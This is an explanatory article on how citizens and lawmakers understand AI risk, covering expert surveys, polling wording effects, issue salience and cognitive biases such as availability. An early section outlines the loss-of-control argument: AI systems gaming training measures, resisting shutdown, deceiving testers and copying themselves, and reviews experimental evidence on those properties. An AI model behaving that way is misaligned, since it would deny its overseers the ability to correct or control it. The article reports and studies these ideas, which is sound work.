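# Public understanding of AI risk and the difficulty of persuading citizens and lawmakers

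## What does a warning about AI ask people to believe?

Public understanding of AI risk is what citizens and lawmakers know, believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence could do. The subject entered ordinary politics after late 2022, when ChatGPT gave anyone with a browser an AI system that could write, code, analyse images and do many other tasks. Since then, researchers and company heads have warned that such systems could one day cause human extinction, including in a one-sentence statement in 2023 and a book in 2025. Anyone who gives this warning has to persuade people with little time for the subject to believe a claim that specialists dispute, about something that has not happened.

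### The kinds of risk

Warnings about AI cover much more than extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, sorts the dangers of the most capable systems into three groups. Malicious use is the use of AI for fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks or the design of a biological weapon. Malfunctions range from accidents, such as an invented fact in a medical answer, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job loss, arise from the spread of AI through the economy.

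Many warnings about AI concern present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as lost jobs, fraud, bias or harm to children. Existential risk is the narrower possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Scams that use AI have documented victims, while the case for existential risk rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

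People can understand the danger of a scammer using a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money without any theory. The usual warning about existential risk from AI depends on theory, and to believe it they have to accept three claims in a row.

The first belief is that AI will become far more capable than it is now, perhaps reaching superintelligence, which means far exceeding human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Progress has been fast, but Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that the pace up to 2030 will slow, hold steady or accelerate sharply.

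The second claim is that the goals of such a system may not match ours. A "goal" here means the outcome toward which a system's behaviour tends, and implies no malice. Developers build a modern system by training a neural network, a web of connected processing units. They adjust the strengths of the connections until the outputs score well on some measure, instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. The measure stands in for what the developers want, but a system can score well on it without doing what they want. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put Russell's argument to AI researchers, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

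Third, we may be unable to correct the system once it goes wrong. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a strongly goal-directed system would tend to acquire resources and resist interference. If it could also deceive its testers or copy itself elsewhere, people might not get a second chance to correct it. Even if the system never resisted, people could lose control more slowly by handing one decision after another to AI, out of trust or competitive pressure, until oversight becomes impractical.

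To estimate the chance that all three claims are true, a listener can judge each one assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiply the probabilities. Someone who gives each claim a 90 percent chance ends up at 73 percent for all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 50 percent each the result is 12.5 percent, and at 30 percent each it is under 3 percent. Two people can follow the same argument, differ moderately at each step, and end up with probabilities that would justify quite different policies.

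*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines the later links by reviewing 19 experimental studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. It rates six of the eight "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. Experiments point toward these properties but have serious weaknesses, above all that an artificial test may reveal little about behaviour in real use. The results on replication conflicted. Those on situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against models having it, although Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. Half of the review's authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns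 for limits on advanced AI, so one might have expected a stronger verdict. The review covers only systems up to mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken.

Some of that gap in the evidence may never close, because no responsible laboratory would release a dangerous system to see whether it escapes. Uuk and colleagues therefore expect the evidence for loss of control to look weaker than the evidence for risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. This is a fair point, but it is awkward to put to a sceptic, who hears that the proof is missing and that its absence should not count for much.

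### What makes the threat abstract

Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the risk of a permanent loss of control over AI. In a river town that floods, older residents remember the last flood, and engineers can use the record of past ones to estimate how often the water will reach a given height. The nearest evidence about losing control of AI comes from experiments and smaller incidents, and each listener has to decide how far to extrapolate from them.

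A planner can also list the streets that the flood would put under water, and the people who live there know the warning is about them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. That is nearly everyone, so no particular person or constituency has a reason to feel singled out.

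People who warn about AI will probably be wrong if they name a year, but they sound vague if they don't. River forecasts give some days' notice and flood maps give odds per year, but for AI, even researchers' forecasts change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same event, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Kestin and Soares (2026) also note, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted.

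Citizens have to take on trust how AI could cause harm, whereas anyone can see how a flood does its damage. Developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly, tests before release do not reliably predict how the models will behave afterwards, and companies keep much of what they do know to themselves.

Finally, unlike a flood, AI brings benefits, and they arrive before the worst of the feared harm. By the time Bengio and colleagues wrote, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, so a legislator who asks for restraint is asking people to risk something they already have. The benefits and the harm also come from the same source, since the skill that lets a system write useful software also helps a criminal write malware.

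Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Flood planners face a mild form of this problem, since they can at least observe the river.

### What AI researchers think

Specialists disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so asking them may not make an abstract threat easier to judge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, puts the chance at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). These people are not all estimating the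 same event. Some give no time limit, and "doom" can mean extinction or a lasting loss of power. The second paper reports that the experts who know least about AI safety concepts worry least. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues looked beyond the famous names and surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the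 wider one that contains it, so the wording seems to have affected the answers. The same thing had happened in 2022.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics and suspects that it drew people keen to have their voices heard. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of very advanced AI had the same 5 percent median. That is a good answer to the charge that activists skewed the result. But Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction rather than other disasters, so the survey does not support headlines about "a 5 percent chance of extinction."

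A newer British study, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the reverse. The team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024, asked them to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent of answers, and AI alignment and control, counted separately, in 4.0 percent. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

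The answers show only that few researchers put extinction first. Those who put something else first may still be concerned about extinction. For example, someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance and regards a wave of fraud as certain can honestly write "fraud".

How many researchers report a concern depends on how the question is asked. Misinformation shows this better than extinction does, because researchers clearly care about it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues showed researchers a list of scenarios, and 86 percent thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the British survey's open question, 8.8 percent raised it. These were different samples in different years, but something similar happened within the British survey. The use of data without consent was among the top three harms that researchers picked from a list, but when they wrote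 freely, 4.0 percent mentioned privacy and 1.1 percent training data. A closed question reminds people of a risk and lets them express concern about many at once, while an open question with room for "one thing" makes them choose, which spreads their answers across fifty topics.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. That bar is much lower than the one in the 2023 survey, which helps explain why these results sound far more alarming.

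Answers also depend on who is asked. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put a version of the 2023 extinction question to people who had come to hear a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. Kestin and Soares had also told the audience to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers.

Public understanding of AI risk can only partly mean knowing the right answers. A pollster can check whether people know that chatbots invent facts, or that engineers do not write a model's behaviour by hand. But there is no agreed answer for the probability of catastrophe. Some serious researchers would agree with a citizen who says 5 percent, and others with one who says 20 percent.

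### Concern, awareness, salience and support

The difference between open and closed questions matters just as much in polls of the public, which can measure four different things. Concern is how worried a person says they are when asked about a given risk. Awareness is whether the person names the risk without a prompt, though many polls use the word for how much someone has heard about AI, which is a weaker test. Salience is how high the issue ranks against other issues when people vote, act or set priorities. Support for a policy is whether a person favours a particular measure when an interviewer describes it.

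An interviewer asks Marta, a hypothetical nurse, what worries her most about AI. She talks about the fake voice messages her mother keeps getting and doesn't mention extinction, so she scores zero on awareness of existential risk. When the interviewer then asks how worried she is that AI could threaten human survival, she sincerely answers "very." She also readily supports a law that requires safety tests before a company releases a powerful system. But when she ranks twelve issues by their weight in her vote, she puts hospital staffing first, rent second and AI eleventh.

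A campaigner could accurately quote this interview with Marta to show that voters fear extinction and want regulation, and an opponent could quote it just as accurately to show that extinction never crosses their minds and that no politician will lose a seat over it. Her neighbour, a programmer, might instead bring up extinction immediately and treat AI as his top voting issue, yet oppose the testing law because he expects it to protect the biggest companies from competition.

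*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, warns against inferring behaviour from attitudes in this way. What people think about AI differs from what they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. In the 189 public opinion studies reviewed, the latest from 2023, 88 percent of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 4 percent with feelings and 7 percent with behaviour. From such surveys, a politician could have learned Marta's opinions in some detail but little about her vote.

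## How worried are citizens about AI, and how much does it weigh with them?

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked 1,202 American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned, 38 percent very and 35 percent somewhat. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

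When the same respondents had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about harm from autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But a forced choice doesn't show how many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

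Majorities also want AI companies restrained. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 percent opposed it. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of them called the pace too fast, 8 percent too slow and a quarter about right. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month, 55 percent thought slower development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing.

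Whether Americans have become more worried is harder to say. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent ever since. The one big jump came after the release of ChatGPT, and three years of further warnings did not add to it. (The latest of these surveys dates from June 2026, too early to register any effect of that summer's incidents with AI agents.)

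Answers to other questions did change in 2026, so whether Americans turned against AI that year depends on the question. Nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University in May that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, as Semafor reports. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. But the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives barely changed, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in September.

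### How wording moves the numbers

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 that used random sampling and had between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents each. Roser left out opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random, 3 percent agreed.

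Much of the difference among the five results comes from whether the pollster offered a middle answer. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post, had people choose between good and bad. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57 percent chose bad and 42 percent chose good. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey in which four in ten expected neither a positive nor a negative effect, or weren't sure.

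| Pollster, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer or none | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% | Political Wire |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% | 11% | Roser |
| Annenberg, mid-year | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
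| Gallup and Bentley, May | More harm or more good | nearly 40% | 9% | just over 50% | Semafor, Roser |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 39% | Roser |

The ratio of negative to positive answers ranges from under 1.4 to 1 in the Ipsos poll to nearly 6 to 1 in Pew's. An industry lobbyist could cite the first to show a divided public, and a campaigner could cite the second to show a hostile one. Many of the 42 percent who chose "good" in the Ipsos poll would probably have taken a middle answer if offered one. Only 2 percent called AI "extremely good" for society, while 17 percent called it "extremely bad".

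Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63 percent saw a risk that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Earlier that year, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and 27 percent said "likely" (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

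The three results on Americans' fear of extinction from AI (73, 63 and 27 percent) are compatible even if nobody changed their mind, though different samples and dates may account for some of the gap. A person who gives extinction a 5 percent chance, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, can truthfully be very concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, see a risk that it could end humanity, and call that outcome unlikely. Quinnipiac's question measures worry about a possibility, while The Argument's measures how likely people think it is. The Quinnipiac result supports Roser's statement that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, but it would not support the claim that most expect extinction.

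Some survey questions about AI risk reveal little about how worried people are. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, asked 2,000 adults whether "AI could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The question gave examples, including nuclear and biological weapons and blackmail. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Criminals already use AI for fraud, so "yes" is the correct answer whether or not the respondent is worried.

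Polls can also make opinions look firmer than they are by leaving out a "not sure" option. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so Pew often includes that option. On some questions, about a fifth of respondents choose it, but only 2 percent gave no answer to Quinnipiac's survival question. The comparison isn't exact, because saying how one feels is easier than predicting what AI will do, but some of the 73 percent probably formed their opinion only when asked.

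### Findings that hold whatever the wording

Opinion of AI clearly leans negative. All five surveys in Roser's comparison found more negative than positive views, whether or not they offered a middle answer, and whether they asked about people's own lives or the country. In the newest poll, conducted by Reuters/Ipsos in December 2026, more than half of Americans called AI harmful to humanity and 13 percent saw a positive effect on society, according to Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report.

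People prefer caution over speed just as consistently. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30 percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Together, that is 77 percent for a slower pace. In other polls, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, and 55 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good. The share favoring caution varies by more than 20 points across the three polls, but it is always a majority, and the opposite view never gets much support.

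Most respondents still choose safety when a poll sets it against leadership in AI. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 percent chose safety and 14 percent chose staying at the forefront of AI innovation. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about keeping a lead over other countries, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose the lead.

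These majorities are easy to overrate because respondents had to give up very little to agree. The only drawback mentioned in Quinnipiac's question about safety standards was "if it slows down AI development", and most people would welcome a slowdown, since most already think AI is moving too fast. Nobody asked whether they would accept higher prices or a smaller pension fund. The polls are good evidence that a politician who votes for safety rules will not offend the public, but weaker evidence that the public would defend those rules once they cost somebody money.

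The share of people who "fear extinction" depends on how the question is worded, so anyone quoting a figure should quote the question with it. People plausibly worry more about human misuse than about autonomous agents, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one forced-choice question.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

Once a pollster mentions AI, the poll can't show who would have thought of it unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more public awareness of the subject, avoids this problem by asking American adults to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware, but treats "technology" as too vague.

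In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 7 percent of respondents mentioned AI. The share rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It reached 34 percent in 2026, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

The Observatory gives its sample size as 300, which is small enough for luck to matter. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95 percent margin of error is about

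1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The latest survey's figure of 34 percent has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or 5.4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 39 percent. If the previous survey also had 300 respondents, its figure of 24 percent has a margin of 4.8 points, which gives a range of 19 to 29 percent.

Although the two ranges touch, the surveys are good evidence that awareness rose. Two samples will rarely both miss by their full margins in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. It is √(5.4² + 4.8²), or about 7.2 points, which means the 10-point rise could be anything from about 3 to 17 points. If awareness had not changed, a gap this large would turn up by chance in fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys.

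The rise is therefore probably real, at least among the kind of people who take these surveys. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster, but the data are too weak to show this. Awareness grew by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025, or 0.45 points a month. If the latest survey came about ten months later, awareness has since grown by 1 point a month. The difference between the two rates is 0.55 points a month, with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the data are also consistent with a steady rise. The rise over the whole period, from 7 to 34 percent, is beyond reasonable doubt because it is more than four times its margin of error.

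All of these margins assume a random sample, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, an online panel whose members sign up to take studies for money. No formula accounts for how these people differ from everybody else. They may spend more time online, for example, and so hear more about AI. A difference that stays the same from year to year would distort the level of awareness but not the trend, while a change in the panel could explain some of the rise. Respondents may now use chatbots to answer open questions, for instance, and a chatbot asked to name three causes of human extinction may well include AI. The Observatory's author concedes that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34 percent is not very meaningful on its own, though the title applies it to "the US public".

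A larger British survey used the same kind of open question and found much less awareness. In the summer of 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 adults, also on Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other traits. It estimated that 9 percent of Britons would name AI. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 percent and pandemics at 37 percent. Even asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events reached 25 percent.

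The British figures also show that more people choose AI when it appears on a list. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had shown Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. About 17 percent picked AI or robots, nearly twice the unprompted share in the Rethink Priorities survey, even though YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only about two causes each while most of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three. Fewer picks should lower the percentages, and climate change did get a lower share in YouGov's poll, at 38 percent.

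Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of extinction by AI but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it might look silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem respectable. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but the difference matters to anyone trying to persuade the public. People need to hear the idea if the first is right, and to hear that other sensible people hold it if the second is.

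People may name a cause of extinction without thinking it likely, or think it likely without naming it. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 percent, though the most common answer was about 1 percent. People who would never raise the subject will still give an alarming estimate when asked.

### Why wide concern carries little weight

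The Argument's poll is the clearest evidence that voters can think extinction from AI likely and still rank other issues higher. In that poll, 27 percent of voters thought it likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2 percent of all voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Of the other 73 percent of voters, between 5 and 6 percent ranked AI in their top two, or about 4 percent of all voters. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who thought AI would likely wipe out humanity were hardly more inclined than others to treat it as a leading issue.

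The same pattern appeared a year earlier, in June 2025, when the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet around 60 percent of people in various polls, including this one, were worried about losing control of AI.

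The headline of Jain's article says that voters "don't care", which goes too far. When a question asks for only their top two issues, voters can still care a good deal about the one they would put third. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical as long as people see no effect of AI on their own lives. That fits Marta, who deals with short staffing every shift and rent every month. Extinction has no date, and nothing she could do about it this week would make a visible difference.

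AI may rank low among voters' priorities partly because they see little difference between the parties on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job of handling AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. People who see no difference between the parties on an issue can't use their vote to express a view on it, however strongly they hold that view. If this is what keeps AI low on the list, a visible disagreement between candidates would raise its priority more than further warnings about the danger would.

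Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people see AI as one of many social and economic pressures that make life less secure and seem to favour the rich over them, rather than as a separate problem. The evidence is indirect. It rests largely on findings that women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI, and that poorer people also tend to trust institutions less. But if this is right, surveys that ask people to rank issues understate how much AI matters to them. A translator who fears that software will take her work may well tick "jobs" and leave "AI" blank. The same idea underlies Seismic's advice to campaigners to talk about jobs and children before extinction.

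The priority people give AI can also change much faster than their concern about it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, tracks the share of Americans who pick AI as one of the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share was 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October, the largest rise of any issue that year. Most of the rise came after the summer's incidents with AI agents.

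At 21 percent, AI had drawn level with crime and taxes, which politicians take seriously, but it was still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44) and healthcare (41). Navigator let people choose five issues and The Argument only two, so someone who would put AI fifth counts in Navigator's figure but not in The Argument's. The two figures therefore can't be joined into one trend. Navigator also asked what the government should work on, which is a different question from what would change a person's vote.

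### Who worries more

Democrats worry somewhat more than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. When AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said yes. The second gap may be wider partly because Donald Trump is president. A question about the pace of AI in the United States is partly about how the country is being run, and Democrats have more reason to be critical of that under Trump.

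The parties are closer on what the government should do. Similar shares of each told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. In Navigator's poll, 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation. You still can't tell someone's opinion on AI from their party. The parties differ more on whether to prioritise the environment and competition with other countries.

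Women are more anxious about AI than men, by about as much as Democrats are more anxious than Republicans. In Navigator's poll, 45 percent of women and 34 percent of men were more anxious than hopeful, as were 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans. Another 21 percent of women and 35 percent of men were more hopeful. Mothers and fathers differed even more. Among mothers, 46 percent were more anxious and 21 percent more hopeful, while among fathers, 29 percent were more anxious and 37 percent more hopeful.

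People who feel economically insecure also tend to be more anxious about AI. Among those who felt uneasy about their own finances or negative about the economy, 49 percent were more anxious about AI and 23 percent more hopeful. Among those who felt confident, 29 percent were more anxious and 44 percent more hopeful. This fits the idea that anxiety about AI reflects a wider insecurity, but AI use could also explain part of the difference if better-off people use AI more at work, because frequent users were much more hopeful than people who rarely or never use it. Familiarity with AI might reduce fear, or fearful people might avoid using it.

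Young adults' views suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't always reduce worry about it. They took up AI early, yet nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Gallup and Bentley that it does more harm than good, a higher share than among all adults. They also drove the rise in worries about the environment and education that Pew found in October.

Within the United States, frequent AI users and financially secure people worry less about AI, but wealthy countries with many daily users tend to worry more than other countries. Gallup calls this international pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, likewise found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global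 attitudes toward AI* reports that a majority of Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent call it positive.

This is consistent, because differences between countries can have different causes from differences between people within one country. For instance, Indians may expect more from economic change than Germans do, regardless of what either group thinks of chatbots. Campaigners therefore can't assume that American polls, which supply most of the evidence, reflect opinion in Brazil or India, or that people in a country will worry less about AI as more of them use it.

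### What people take AI to be

When people tell a pollster that they are worried about AI, it is often unclear what they have in mind. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The 2026 question used only the term "artificial intelligence (AI)", and by then many respondents would have thought of chatbots. Some of the rise in Pew's figure from 37 to 52 percent may reflect a change in what people understand by AI, as well as in how they feel about it.

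The Existential Risk Observatory's rule for counting answers has the same problem. It counts a respondent who writes "robots" as aware of existential risk from AI, but that person may be thinking of *The Terminator* rather than anything like the researchers' argument about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues think that films help people picture a loss of control but also lead them to treat it as entertainment.

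Pew keeps its questions simple. Yam says the centre asks about general attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". This is sensible, because people can't give meaningful answers to questions they don't understand. But these polls can't show how many people have come across the idea that an AI system could pursue the wrong goal, or that its developers might be unable to correct it.

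## How do people judge a danger they have never seen?

People have limited time, information and attention, so they rely on shortcuts to make decisions. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this. To decide how much to worry about losing control of AI, a perfectly rational citizen would need to list everything society could do about it, work out the consequences of each option and their probabilities, and weigh the results against everything else she cares about, which nobody has time to do. Shortcuts often serve people well, but many of them draw on past cases, and there are no past cases of a permanent loss of control over AI.

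### Searching until an answer is good enough

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (2018) describes a choice as a search. People start with an aspiration level, a sense of how good an option has to be, and take the first option that reaches it. Simon called this "satisficing". Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a price she has in mind, without waiting to see what other buyers would pay. Aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

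People can satisfice with opinions, which means settling for one that is good enough. A voter who wonders whether AI could wipe out humanity may settle on "the companies wouldn't release anything that dangerous", which is adequate for a chat at work. Finding a better answer would take her many evenings and change almost nothing she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Strict theory requires her to calculate the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the work. One vote rarely decides an election, so a voter has little to gain from a well-researched opinion on AI.

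Simon also noticed that people replace goals they can't measure with goals they can. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, two officials agreed on the aims of the city's playgrounds but kept fighting over the money. Neither could calculate how much good another dollar would do. The public works official saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the recreation official saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance, so each judged spending by his own standard.

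Preventing human extinction is an extreme case of a goal that nobody can measure. A legislator cannot check next year whether a law has lowered the risk, but she can count prosecutions for AI fraud. Simon's theory would therefore predict that officials gradually turn their attention to present harms, even if they accept the argument about existential risk.

### What comes easily to mind

People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. It is easier to think of words that start with R, like "river", than words with R as the third letter, like "bird". Paying people for accuracy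 didn't help.

In another of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who said which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the one with the famous names. A separate group tried to write down the names and remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

A 2016 project replicated the letter effect in about 2,900 people, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The result confirms that people make the mistake but doesn't fully explain why, since they might judge by how many examples they recall or by how quickly the examples come to mind.

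Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the likelihood of an event with no past examples by trying to imagine a story that leads to it from the present. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible. They did not test this part of the theory, but it fits AI well. Most people can imagine each step of a phone scam, but few can imagine the steps that lead from a chatbot to the end of humanity. People also tend to imagine simple stories in which few things change, so they have trouble picturing many companies, governments and AI systems reacting to one another.

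*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) was an early attempt to apply this research to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. As evidence, he cited how people respond to floods. People refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and those who live on flood plains treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams make floods rarer, but the people they protect take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up.

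After years of AI inventing facts and being used for petty fraud, people might similarly conclude that this is as bad as AI gets. The analogy could fail, though, because a small incident may make a large one easier to imagine.

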